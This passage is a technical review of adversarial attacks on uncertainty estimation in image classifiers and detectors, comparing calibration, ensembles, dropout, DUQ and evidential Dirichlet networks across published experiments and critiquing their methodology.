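On this reading, the attacks on Grounding DINO, which detects whatever a text prompt describes, usually left the box in place and lowered its score. Dividing the logits by a temperature would shift attacked and clean scores together, so the operator could recover the missed people only by also accepting more false boxes.

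Attacks that change the label can also damage calibration. In *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026), the expected calibration error of a detector for AI-generated images rose from 0.167 to 0.251 when the attacker altered only a band at the bottom of each image, and to 0.237 when the band was at the top. The detector became overconfident about the generated images it misclassified. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) found systematic miscalibration in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, under attacks on the label with a perturbation budget of only 1/255.

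The attack by Khanmohammadi and colleagues on vision-language models reversed the ranking of answers by confidence. Recalibration that only stretches or squeezes the confidence scores would not fix this, because it preserves their order. The acceptance threshold they set on clean data, much as a defender fits a temperature, also failed. For one model on the POPE benchmark, the accuracy of answers above the threshold fell from 74.4% to 18.2% under attack, on a set of questions where half the model's answers were correct.

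Language models that state their confidence in words are open to similar attacks. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025), text changes that had to preserve the model's answer lowered its stated confidence about as much as changes without that requirement.

### What calibration is worth without an attacker

Sensor fusion on clean data needs calibrated scores. Suppose a camera network gives an average score of 0.95 but is right only 80% of the time, while a lidar network gives 0.85 and is right 85% of the time. A car that follows the higher score will usually follow the worse sensor. Temperature scaling, which fits only one number per network, lowers the camera's average score to about 0.80, so the car will more often follow the lidar. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) also uses temperature scaling to compare models, because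 differences in their overall confidence can hide other trends. It cites evidence that calibration deteriorates when the inputs change, so a temperature fitted in clear weather may be wrong in fog.

Obadinma and colleagues also tested three leading adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, on CIFAR-100. Under attack, these networks had calibration errors between 0.209 and 0.248, compared with 0.643 for the temperature-scaled ResNet-50. On clean images, they were worse calibrated than the ResNet-50, with errors between 0.137 and 0.190 compared with 0.034, and less accurate, at 62% to 69% compared with 88%.

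## Making ensemble members and dropout samples agree

With recalibration, the attacker still has only one network to manipulate. Ensembles and dropout networks also express uncertainty through disagreement among their predictions, so an attacker who wants them to look sure has to make those predictions agree. Carlini and Wagner did this for dropout as part of an attack that changes the predicted label. Ledda and colleagues measured how far an attacker can reduce the uncertainty when the answer doesn't have to be wrong.

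### Three objectives for an overconfidence attack

Let $p_s(x)$ be the class probabilities from ensemble member or dropout pass $s$, out of $S$, and let $\bar p(x)$ be their average. Feinman and colleagues' detector used the variance summed over the classes, $V(x)$, which is the average of $\lVert p_s(x)\rVert_2^2$ over $s$ minus $\lVert \bar p(x)\rVert_2^2$.

The minimum variance attack searches within the perturbation budget for the $\delta$ that minimizes $V(x+\delta)$. The ensemble members or dropout samples can agree on any prediction, even a probability of 0.6, so the entropy can stay high.

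It is odd that minimising $\log V$ worked better, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, and the gradient of $\log V$ is the gradient of $V$ divided by a positive number. The logarithm can help only if it was applied to each class separately, or if the raw gradients became too small for accurate arithmetic.

The other two attacks never compute the variance. They choose a class $c$ and push its average probability towards 1:

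$$\min_{\delta}\; -\log \bar p_c(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_p < \varepsilon$$

Pushing the average probability of one class towards 1 forces the members to agree. No member can give a class a probability above 1, so the average can reach 0.999 only if nearly every member's probability is close to 1. More exactly, $\lVert p_s\rVert_2^2$ is at most 1, so if $\bar p_c = 1-\eta$, then the variance satisfies $V \le 1-(1-\eta)^2 \le 2\eta$. At an average of 0.999, $V$ is at most 0.002. The entropy also falls towards zero, which the minimum variance attack does not guarantee.

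In the auto-target attack, which Ledda and colleagues adapted from Carlini and Wagner, $c$ is the most likely wrong class. In the stabilising attack, $c$ is the class the network already predicts.

A three-member, two-class ensemble shows how much this choice matters. Suppose the members' margins for the predicted class are 3, 2 and 1, and a perturbation shifts all three by the same amount.

| Shift in the margins | Average probability of the original class | Predictive variance | Predictive entropy |
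|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean image) | 0.85 | 0.0085 | 0.41 |
| −2 | 0.50 | 0.0356 | 0.69 |
| −4 | 0.15 | 0.0085 | 0.41 |
| −6 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.11 |
| +2 | 0.98 | 0.0003 | 0.11 |

The auto-target attack applies increasingly negative shifts. At −2, one member is on each side of the class boundary and one is on it, and the variance is four times its clean value. The variance returns to its clean value only at −4, when the prediction has already flipped. The stabilising attack reduces the variance to 0.0003 with a shift of 2, while the auto-target attack needs 6. Ledda and colleagues suggest that Carlini and Wagner needed such large perturbations because their attack had to pass through this region of high variance.

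The rise and fall in uncertainty can also mislead a defender into thinking that attacks raise it. Standard attack code saves a perturbed image once it fools the network, which may be when uncertainty is highest. When Ledda and colleagues instead saved the image with the lowest uncertainty, uncertainty under the auto-target attack fell steadily as the budget grew.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Ledda and colleagues trained ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers. For each depth they trained an ensemble of five ordinary networks, plus three networks with built-in dropout at rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. In one more ordinary network, they switched dropout on only at prediction time, which they call dropout injection. A dropout layer follows every convolutional and linear layer.

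The attacks used PGD with 150 steps of 0.002 (about half a grey level) and $L_\infty$ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. The steps add up to almost ten times the largest budget, so the search had plenty of room to change direction. Attacks on dropout used 30 passes per step and 100 for the final measurement.

Before the attacks, the ensemble and the built-in dropout networks had similar uncertainty. At 8/255, every attack reduced the ensemble's variance to about $10^{-6}$, while built-in dropout's variance stayed near $10^{-4}$. Injected dropout started with a higher variance, which made it harder to reduce to zero. The stabilising attack did better overall than the other two on both kinds of dropout, and neither it nor the minimum variance attack reduced accuracy. Ledda and colleagues concluded that ensembles were, surprisingly, the least robust of the techniques they tested and that dropout tended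 to be the most robust.

One likely reason is that the attacker optimises the image against the same five ensemble networks that are later used to evaluate it. A dropout network samples a new random set of units on every pass, so some variation remains however well the attacker has fitted the earlier samples.

The size of the logits may matter too. When all members are nearly certain, the probability left for other classes shrinks roughly as $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the margin, and the variance as $e^{-2m}$. A hundredfold difference in variance corresponds to a difference of only about 2.3 in the margin. If training with dropout makes a network's logits slightly smaller, that alone could produce much of the gap.

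The gap is small in practice. A variance of $10^{-4}$ means that the passes differ by about one percentage point, and a variance of $10^{-6}$ by about a tenth of a point. Feinman and colleagues' detector would accept both as certain at the threshold of 0.02 that Carlini and Wagner used.

### Unfamiliar images, DUQ and segmentation

To test out-of-distribution inputs, Ledda and colleagues mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the networks had never learned, and perturbed only the CIFAR-100 images. Every answer on a CIFAR-100 image is wrong, so a system that accepts every image is right at most 40% of the time. It can do better only by rejecting the most uncertain images first.

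Without an attack, all the techniques were adequate at rejecting unfamiliar images before familiar ones. As the attack budget grew, they began to reject familiar images first. The stabilising attack at 8/255 completely broke the ensemble and injected dropout. Built-in dropout held up better, especially against the minimum variance attack, which is the main support for the claim that dropout is the most robust. But dropout is still not safe, since it came close to the worst possible score on CIFAR-10 in Feng and colleagues' similar test at 8/255.

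DUQ (Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification) needs only one pass. It learns a typical feature vector, or centroid, $e_c$ for each class and compares an image's features $f(x)$ with it using a kernel:

$$K(f(x), e_c) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert f(x)-e_c\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The nearest centroid determines the class, and the distance to it is the uncertainty. Moving an image towards another class's centroid therefore both changes the prediction and lowers the uncertainty, so the attacker does not face the trade-off that slowed the auto-target attack on ensembles.

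On out-of-distribution images, small perturbations quickly ruined DUQ's uncertainty, but accuracy did not fall to zero at larger budgets. Ledda and colleagues suggested that unfamiliar images may start too far from any centroid. However, their attack on DUQ took only ten steps of 0.001, so unless it started from a random point, it could not change a pixel by more than 0.01 (about 2.5/255), whatever the nominal budget. The attack probably stopped short of the larger budgets, so the result is weak evidence about DUQ at 8/255.

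Ledda and colleagues also attacked a network that assigns a class to every pixel of an image and uses dropout to estimate each pixel's uncertainty. The perturbation budget was 2/255. Minimising the variance generally lowered the uncertainty but left it high along the edges of objects, where the prediction has to change abruptly. They then pushed every pixel towards the most common class in the predicted map, usually the background. This reduced both variance and entropy across the image, but it also erased the object, so the output was high-confidence but wrong. Pushing pixels towards a wrong class changed a large region but did not lower the uncertainty as much. Ledda and colleagues illustrate these results with two images and give no averages.

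### Making unfamiliar images look familiar

A year earlier, *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (Zeng, Yue and colleagues, 2022) had used nearly the same objective as the stabilising attack. Its attack was meant to raise the network's confidence in an out-of-distribution image above a threshold $\tau$. Because the number of confident predictions does not change smoothly with the pixels, the attack instead minimised the classification loss for the class the network currently predicts, recomputing that class at each step. The predicted class should be the nearest one, so the image needs a smaller change than it would to reach a chosen target class.

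Besides ensembles and DUQ, they attacked DUE and SNGP, which both put a Gaussian process on top of a neural network's features. They trained on handwritten digits and tested on images of letters (NotMNIST) with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, then trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers (SVHN) with $\varepsilon = 0.016$, about 4/255. The rejection rate is the share of images whose top score is below 0.9. A higher rate is better here because the test images belong to none of the training classes.

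| Method | Letters: entropy | Letters: rejection rate | House numbers: entropy | House numbers: rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.42 → 0.26 | 44% → 26% | 0.45 → 0.34 | 53% → 43% |
| Adversarially trained ensemble, smaller radius | 0.65 → 0.49 | 60% → 44% | 1.01 → 0.65 | 93% → 65% |
| Adversarially trained ensemble, larger radius | 0.72 → 0.58 | 65% → 52% | 1.30 → 1.03 | 98% → 90% |
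| DUQ | 1.29 → 1.02 | 98% → 78% | 1.32 → 0.56 | 100% → 72% |
| DUE | 0.83 → 0.09 | 69% → 1% | 1.26 → 1.05 | 95% → 81% |
| SNGP | 1.22 → 0.23 | 80% → 17% | 1.04 → 0.04 | 90% → 2% |

SNGP collapsed on both tasks and DUE on one. The ensembles seem to lose less, but Zeng and colleagues used a weaker attack on all three, with one step instead of the ten they used on the other methods. They considered this fairer because they had trained the hardened ensembles on one-step FGSM images, but an attacker could still use ten steps against those ensembles.

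The rejection rates at larger budgets on the house numbers show the effect.

| Method | No attack | ε = 0.016 | ε = 0.031 | ε = 0.063 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 53% | 39% | 59% | 76% |
| Adversarially trained ensemble, ε = 0.016 | 93% | 65% | 48% | 42% |
| Adversarially trained ensemble, ε = 0.031 | 98% | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| DUQ | 100% | 72% | 13% | 4% |
| DUE | 95% | 81% | 80% | 82% |
| SNGP | 90% | 2% | 2% | 0% |

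(Zeng and colleagues give the plain ensemble's rate at 0.016 as 39% here and 43% in their main results.)

At $\varepsilon = 0.063$, the ordinary ensemble rejected more images than it did without an attack. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so a competent attack cannot do worse with it. More likely, the attack's one long step overshot the region where the members agree. Zeng and colleagues suggest instead that each dataset has its own best $\varepsilon$.

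The ensembles trained on perturbed images are the most promising. The one trained at radius 0.031 still rejected 70% of the images at twice that radius, whereas DUQ rejected 4%. This shows that such training helps against a one-step attack, but it is unknown how much of that benefit would remain against a 150-step attack.

The DUQ figures also need care, because Zeng and colleagues rescaled outputs that are not probabilities so that they sum to one. If the kernel gives 0.02 for one class and 0.0001 for each of nine others, the image is far from every centroid, but its rescaled score is 0.96, which passes the threshold. DUQ's own measure, the distance to the centroid, would still flag the image, so the attack may not have moved the images as close to the centroids as the rejection rates suggest.

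### Why two experiments rank ensembles and dropout differently

Using ACE, Galil and El-Yaniv found that ensembles were more resilient than single networks and that dropout was not much better than a plain softmax score. Ledda and colleagues found the reverse order, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | ACE, white-box | Ledda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | one, halved if the class changes | 150 |
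| Direction | lowers confidence in correct answers, raises it in wrong ones | raises confidence in all answers |
| Measure | how well the confidence ranks the answers (AURC) | size of the variance and entropy |
| Ensemble's estimate | average softmax score | variance and entropy |
| Dropout layers | standard MobileNetV2 and VGG16, near the output | after every convolutional and linear layer |
| Images | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
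| $L_\infty$ budget | mostly 0.00005 to 0.005 | 0.004 to 0.031 |

The number of attack steps probably matters most for ensembles. A single step cannot suit every member, but an attacker with 150 steps can look for a direction that works against all of them. Zeng and colleagues' one-step results on the plain ensemble fit this explanation.

An attack can also succeed by one measure and fail by the other. Suppose a right answer has a variance of 0.010 and a wrong one 0.040. An attack that divides both by 10,000 would succeed by Ledda and colleagues' measurement on CIFAR-10, but it leaves the wrong answer with the higher variance, so AURC stays the same. An attack that moves them to 0.030 and 0.020 reverses the ranking but leaves the average variance at 0.025, so it would succeed only by AURC.

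The five-member ensemble in the ACE experiment was right on 78% of the images, so the attacker was trying to lower its confidence on most of them. Ledda and colleagues also differed in this respect, since they only tried to raise confidence. An ensemble could resist attempts to lower its confidence and still be easy to push into agreement.

Dropout did better in the later experiment partly because of where the dropout layers were placed. With dropout only near the output, where a perturbation moves all passes together, ACE raised the AURC of VGG16's variance from 112 to 566 (×1000). With dropout after every layer, the attacker faces randomness from the start of the network. Ledda and colleagues' comparison of ensembles and dropout is the better one because they tested both on the same architectures, which Galil and El-Yaniv did not.

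The perturbation budgets barely overlap. ACE's largest usual step, 0.005, is just above Ledda and colleagues' smallest budget of 1/255, or 0.0039. By that point, the ensembles in the ACE experiment had lost most of their advantage over the single network. Both sets of results are therefore consistent with ensembles helping against very small, one-step perturbations and losing that benefit as attacks get larger and take more steps.

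The ACE result supports using an ensemble's average score instead of one network's score when the attacker can make only a small, crude change or does not have the weights. Galil and El-Yaniv did not test the ensemble's variance. Ledda and colleagues' result suggests that the variance of a five-member ensemble is not a reliable warning sign against an attacker who has the weights. It also supports using dropout throughout the network rather than near the output, but it does not support trusting either at 8/255.

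### Larger and more diverse ensembles

Ledda and colleagues argue that a larger ensemble would be more robust but require more processing, though they did not test one. The ACE results also suggest that larger ensembles are more robust, but only against a single-step attack. The computation needed would not be much of an obstacle for an attacker, since running 150 steps against 50 members takes 7,500 passes per image, less than twice as many as the attack on dropout took.

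*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives a theoretical argument for larger ensembles. A Rashomon set is a group of models that fit the data about equally well. If an attack fools each member independently with some probability, the chance that it fools a majority falls exponentially with the number of members. At a probability of 0.3, for example, it fools a majority of five members 16% of the time and a majority of fifteen members 5% of the time.

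The argument holds only if the members are independent or, under the theorem for dependent members, weakly correlated. This is plausible when the attacker builds the perturbation on one model and hopes that it transfers. An attacker with access to all members optimises one perturbation against them jointly, which creates the correlation that the argument excludes. The theorem also concerns wrong votes, and in a stabilising attack the members need not vote wrongly.

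Experiments on diversity have mostly tested attacks on the predicted label. *Diversity-Aware Agnostic Ensemble of Sharpness Minimizers* (2024) trains members to differ from one another. Three ResNet-18 networks trained this way kept 65.5% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 1/255$ and 42.2% at 2/255, compared with 61.3% and 27.6% for an ensemble trained with SAM, which seeks solutions less sensitive to weight changes. The attack took ten steps and, according to the paper, was deliberately weak because none of the methods aimed at adversarial robustness.

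*AdROD* (2026) is closer to the car example. It defends object detectors with an ensemble whose weights come from smaller networks, and tests it against attacks on stop signs. Attack success fell as the ensemble grew, with little further gain beyond ten members. Attacks succeeded 61% of the time when members differed only in their weights, 50% when they differed only in the functions they compute, and about 20% when they differed in both. Part of the protection comes from the voting rule, which keeps any object that at least one member detects, so an attacker has to silence all of them. The rule slightly lowers accuracy on clean images, since every extra member can add false detections. It also does not make the members' disagreement a better measure of uncertainty.

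Disagreement may be a weak signal even when the attacker ignores most of the ensemble. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) compared how well different measures detect perturbations aimed at a single model. Measures of epistemic uncertainty, which depend on disagreement, did worse than those of total or aleatoric uncertainty. Smith and Gal had hoped for the opposite from mutual information. The paper adds that an attacker could make the detection useless by including a constraint on the uncertainty.

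### Making the average prediction uncertain

The attacks so far make the ensemble look surer. Ledda and colleagues' group later took up the opposite case in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, with an underconfidence attack that pulls the prediction towards equal probabilities for all $K$ classes:

$$\min_{\delta}\; -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x+\delta)$$

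Like Dang and colleagues' objective, the attack that raises entropy continues after the top two classes tie. Running it alongside the stabilising attack gives the uncertainty span, the difference between the highest and lowest entropy that an attacker can reach within the budget. With ten classes, the span is at most $\ln 10$, or 2.30. A narrow span limits how much any attack can change that image's entropy. The paper measured the span on 23 adversarially trained single networks. It says that only the 2023 experiments had studied epistemic uncertainty under attack, but Galil and El-Yaniv had attacked the variance of dropout passes two years earlier.

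*Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) adds the condition that the prediction stays correct while the top probability falls as low as possible. This fits the case of the car whose camera detects a pedestrian but that follows its lidar.

The best evidence for a model that averages many predictions comes from Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*. They trained a small Bayesian network, with two hidden layers of ten units, on handwritten digits. One attack pulled the network's average probabilities for digits towards one tenth each, and another raised its confidence on images of letters. With an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, about 4.6/255 per pixel if spread evenly, the difference in entropy between digits and letters almost disappeared. Raising the entropy was easier than lowering it, and Obadinma and colleagues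 found the same asymmetry in softmax scores. The network is far smaller than the ResNets in the other experiments, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

Arce and colleagues also used Bayesian linear regression to show when an attacker can raise the epistemic part of the uncertainty. With known noise $\sigma^2$, the predictive variance at an input $x$ is

$$x^\top \Lambda_n^{-1} x + \sigma^2$$

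The attacker can change only the first term, because the noise does not depend on $x$. The matrix $\Lambda_n$ grows with the amount of data, so with many observations the first term is small and the attacker can change little. With ten observations, the attack moved most inputs away from the training data, where the variance is higher. With 1,000, it could not change the variance of a model with independent inputs. It succeeded when the two inputs were almost perfectly correlated, because the data then barely covered one direction, as happens in thousands of directions for an image classifier.

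Raising the entropy of the average prediction does not necessarily raise the disagreement between members, so it might not affect a system that weights the camera by its ensemble variance. Galil and El-Yaniv's direct attack on dropout variance tried to make the dropout passes disagree on correct answers. An attacker could do the same to an ensemble by maximising $V$ instead of minimising it.

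## Evidential networks under label attacks and uncertainty attacks

To make an ensemble or a dropout network appear confident, an attacker has to make many predictions agree. An evidential network outputs a single prediction along with its vacuity, so the attacker has no disagreement to remove. Sensoy and colleagues claimed "endurance against adversarial perturbations" as one of the two main strengths of these networks, but their experiment was a much weaker test than the later attacks on ensembles and dropout.

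### The one-step test behind the claim

Sensoy and colleagues trained an evidential version of LeNet, a small convolutional network, on handwritten digits and on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Its accuracy on clean images was 99.3% and 83%, respectively, close to that of the other methods. They then perturbed the test images with FGSM, using each network's own weights, and plotted accuracy and uncertainty as the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ grew. On the digits, dropout kept the highest accuracy but stayed confident in all its predictions, including the wrong ones. The evidential network was less accurate but very uncertain about its mistakes. On the CIFAR-10 classes, it was also more uncertain about its mistakes than the other networks.

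FGSM takes one step and is designed only to change the label, so it often leaves an image close to a class boundary, where any sensible uncertainty estimate is high. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the dropout detector looked reliable against FGSM but failed against PGD.

The experiment also measured entropy instead of vacuity. To compare all the networks on one scale, Sensoy and colleagues used the entropy of the expected class probabilities, as a percentage of its maximum. Evenly split evidence gives the maximum entropy even when vacuity is low. A car that weights its camera by total evidence would give it the same weight for Dirichlet parameters of (11, 11, 11) as for (31, 1, 1).

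This comparison excluded deep ensembles on the grounds that their training had included adversarial examples, which was unfair to the other methods. The claim of superior endurance therefore does not extend to ensembles, which were among the strongest alternatives.

The output layer may explain part of the good result. Sensoy and colleagues suggest a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If one long FGSM step pushes every raw output below zero, the network has no evidence for any class and its uncertainty is maximal. The gradient of the evidence is then exactly zero, so a simple iterative attack would also get stuck there. An attacker can avoid this problem by using the gradients of the raw outputs before the ReLU.

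### Computing and raising the total evidence

The total evidence $S$ depends on the input through the evidence $e_k = g(z_k)$ that the output function $g$ produces from each raw output $z_k$. The gradient of $S$ with respect to the input is

$$\nabla_x S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} g'(z_k)\,\nabla_x z_k$$

An attacker can compute this gradient exactly with one forward and one backward pass. This requires no sampling, because the network has no random units, and no correct label, because the formula does not contain one. Vacuity is $K/S$, so any step that raises $S$ lowers it.

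Label attacks and evidence attacks can change a network's outputs in different directions. Suppose a three-class network applies ReLU to raw outputs of (2, 1.5, −1). The evidence is (2, 1.5, 0), $S$ is 6.5 and the vacuity is 0.46. A label attack that takes 1 from the first output and adds 1 to the second changes the predicted class but leaves $S$ at 6.5, so vacuity alone could not reveal the attack. An evidence attack that adds 1 to both outputs raises $S$ to 8.5 and lowers the vacuity to 0.35 without changing the class.

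None of the usual output functions sets an upper limit on $S$, whereas a softmax score can't exceed 1 and a predictive variance can't fall below 0. The output functions differ in how fast $S$ grows. The table shows the evidence for one class in a ten-class network where the other nine classes have none, with the vacuity in brackets. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU, $\ln(1+e^z)$.

| Raw output | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential |
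|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 (1.00) | 0.13 (0.99) | 0.14 (0.99) |
| 3 | 3 (0.77) | 3.05 (0.77) | 20.1 (0.33) |
| 5 | 5 (0.67) | 5.01 (0.67) | 148 (0.06) |
| 8 | 8 (0.56) | 8.00 (0.56) | 2,981 (0.003) |

Adding 3 to the raw output adds about 3 units of evidence with ReLU or softplus but multiplies the evidence by about 20 with the exponential. The rows do not show how each network would behave after training, because a ReLU network can learn much larger raw outputs to reach the same vacuity. The exponential is still the riskiest choice if a fusion rule uses $S$ directly, because a moderate shift in the raw outputs can give one sensor more evidence than all the others combined.

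Softplus and the exponential have positive slopes everywhere, so an attacker can always find a direction that raises the evidence. With ReLU, the attacker may have to optimize the raw outputs first.

One way to slow the growth is to limit how much the network can amplify a change in its input. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2025) combines an exponential output with spectral normalisation, which rescales each layer's weights to limit that layer's amplification. If the whole network amplifies changes by at most a factor $L$, a perturbation of $L_2$ length $r$ moves each raw output by at most $Lr$. ReLU and softplus evidence then changes by at most $Lr$ per class, while exponential evidence can change by a factor of up to $e^{Lr}$, which is 7.4 when $Lr = 2$.

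### Four Dirichlet networks

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, ran the first large study of attacks on networks that output a Dirichlet distribution. The numbers below come from that first version. They tested four networks:

- EvNet is the evidential network that Sensoy and colleagues designed.
- PriorNet learns from familiar and unfamiliar images. Its training target is a Dirichlet concentrated on the right class for familiar images and a flat one for unfamiliar ones.
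- DDNet imitates an ensemble. Its training maximises the likelihood of the ensemble members' predictions under the Dirichlet distribution that it outputs.
- PostNet estimates how densely the training data cover the region around an input's features and assigns more evidence where the coverage is denser.

They used differential entropy as the main measure of uncertainty. It measures how widely the Dirichlet distribution spreads over the possible sets of class probabilities $p$:

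$$h(\alpha) = -\int \mathrm{Dir}(p\mid\alpha)\,\ln \mathrm{Dir}(p\mid\alpha)\,dp$$

Higher values mean more uncertainty, and the values can be negative. For three classes:

| Dirichlet parameters | Vacuity | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1.00 | −0.69 |
| (2, 1, 1) | 0.75 | −0.96 |
| (11, 11, 11) | 0.09 | −2.36 |
| (31, 1, 1) | 0.09 | −4.99 |

Unlike vacuity, differential entropy differs between the last two rows. An attacker can lower it by adding evidence, concentrating the evidence on one class, or both.

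### Label attacks do not raise an alarm

In one test, PGD changed the predicted class, and Kopetzki and colleagues checked whether the uncertainty gave the attacked images away. They scored this with AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged images that really are of the kind the detector is looking for, and recall is the share of such images that it flags. Unlike the AUC in the earlier detection experiments, AUC-PR does not always give random guessing 50%. Its chance level is the share of images that are of the wanted kind. If that share is $\pi$, the worst possible ranking scores

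$$1 - \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\pi}$$

With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, guessing scores 50% and the worst ranking scores 30.7%. The lowest results for CIFAR-10 are just above 31%, which suggests that the evaluation used equal numbers of each.

| Network | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 | r = 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 63.4 | 66.9 | 42.1 | 32.9 | 31.6 | 31.2 |
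| PriorNet | 53.3 | 56.0 | 55.6 | 49.2 | 42.2 | 35.4 |
| DDNet | 55.8 | 60.5 | 57.3 | 38.7 | 32.3 | 31.4 |
| EvNet | 48.4 | 46.9 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 44.5 | 42.5 |

The radius $r$ is the maximum $L_2$ norm of the perturbation. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.2 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by 0.9/255, less than one grey level, and a radius of 4.0 changes it by about 18/255.

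For PostNet, PriorNet and DDNet, small label attacks raised the uncertainty slightly and large ones lowered it, as Ledda and colleagues found for ensembles. At $r = 4.0$, PostNet and DDNet gave lower uncertainty for almost every attacked image than for the clean ones.

EvNet's uncertainty was never better than guessing at telling attacked images from clean ones. It was about the same for both at every radius, which contradicts the high uncertainty that Sensoy and colleagues found under FGSM. One possible reason is that a label attack can move evidence from one class to another without changing the total, as in the three-class example. Another is that the attack got stuck on images whose raw outputs were all negative and left them nearly unchanged. The scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

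Only PostNet clearly succeeded, and only on Sensorless, a dataset of measurements from electric motors. Its AUC-PR fell to 36.9% at $r = 0.5$ but reached 85.0% at $r = 2.0$ and 99.0% at $r = 4.0$. Large perturbations of tabular data apparently fall in regions where PostNet had no training data, and its density estimate reflects this. The same mechanism did not help on images.

### Spotting correct answers when few remain

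Kopetzki and colleagues also tested whether a network's uncertainty could identify its correct answers. It did this well on clean inputs but drastically worse under label attacks.

Part of that fall comes from the metric. AUC-PR here counts correctly classified images as positives, so its chance level is the network's accuracy, which a label attack directly reduces. Suppose an uncertainty estimate ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one 80% of the time, both before and after an attack. The table shows how its AUC-PR changes, assuming that the share of wrong answers accepted is the fourth power of the share of correct answers accepted.

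| Accuracy | AUC-PR of the estimate | AUC-PR of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 90% |
| 50% | 84% | 50% |
| 10% | 53% | 10% |
| 1% | 26% | 1% |

The AUC-PR falls from 97% to 53% even though the estimate separates right from wrong answers exactly as well as before. A low score after a strong label attack therefore does not show that the attack damaged the uncertainty estimate. Showing damage would require comparing the score with the remaining accuracy or using a measure that does not depend on accuracy, such as the ordinary AUC. The detection results for label attacks do not have this problem, because the share of attacked images is the same at every radius.

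### Uncertainty attacks on familiar and unfamiliar images

The more direct test used PGD to attack the differential entropy itself. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar ones from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. One version raised the uncertainty of the CIFAR-10 images and left the SVHN images unchanged. The other lowered the uncertainty of the SVHN images. The scores are AUC-PR.

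| Network | Attacked images | No attack | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvNet | familiar | 80.3 | 62.4 | 45.4 | 21.7 | 17.9 | 15.6 |
| EvNet | unfamiliar | 80.3 | 58.2 | 46.5 | 34.6 | 28.0 | 21.0 |
| PostNet | familiar | 81.8 | 64.3 | 47.2 | 22.4 | 17.6 | 16.4 |
| PostNet | unfamiliar | 81.8 | 60.5 | 40.7 | 23.3 | 21.8 | 18.1 |
| DDNet | familiar | 82.8 | 71.4 | 59.2 | 28.9 | 16.0 | 15.4 |
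| DDNet | unfamiliar | 82.8 | 72.0 | 57.2 | 20.8 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| PriorNet | familiar | 54.4 | 40.1 | 30.0 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| PriorNet | unfamiliar | 54.4 | 40.7 | 30.7 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 15.4 |

At a radius of 0.2, EvNet's score fell from about 80% to about 45% in both versions.

These scores make sense if the familiar images are the class to detect. Guessing then scores 27.8% rather than 50%, and the worst possible ranking scores 15.4%, which is what DDNet and PriorNet scored. Kopetzki and colleagues describe the unfamiliar images as the class to detect, but the test sets contain 26,032 unfamiliar SVHN images and 10,000 familiar CIFAR-10 images. Unfamiliar images would then make up 72% of the total, and no ranking could score below 51%. On the assumption that familiar images are the class to detect, EvNet at $r = 0.2$ was badly damaged but still clearly better than guessing. At $r =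 0.5$ it was worse than guessing when the attacker perturbed familiar images, and still slightly better when the attacker perturbed unfamiliar ones.

The difference between the two versions is consistent with Obadinma and colleagues' finding that lowering softmax confidence was easier than raising it. For EvNet, the difference may also arise because an unfamiliar image that produces no positive raw output gives a ReLU network no gradient, so a plain PGD attack would leave the image unchanged. If so, an attack on the raw outputs would do more damage than the table shows.

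DDNet was the most robust at small radii, scoring 57% to 59% at $r = 0.2$. It imitates an ensemble in a single forward pass, which seems to make its uncertainty somewhat harder for attacks to change, but this advantage is gone by $r = 1.0$.

On the motor data, with two of the eleven classes held out as unfamiliar, EvNet's score fell faster. Perturbing the familiar inputs at $r = 0.1$ cut it from 66.5% to 30.5%. The lowest scores in that test were about 26.5%.

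Malinin and Gales claim in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* that PriorNet is more adversarially robust when trained with the two distributions in its Kullback–Leibler divergence loss reversed. The order matters because the divergence is not symmetric. Kopetzki and colleagues write PriorNet's loss with the target distribution first, which is the ordinary order, so their results may not carry over to the reversed version.

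### Certificates and the trade-off after robust training

A failed attack does not prove that a network is robust, so Kopetzki and colleagues also computed guarantees. Randomized smoothing, the method they adapted, works as follows:

1. Choose a threshold for the differential entropy, so that the network gives a yes-or-no answer: familiar or unfamiliar. They picked the threshold that classified the most validation images correctly.
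2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image.
3. Run the copies through the network and take the majority answer.
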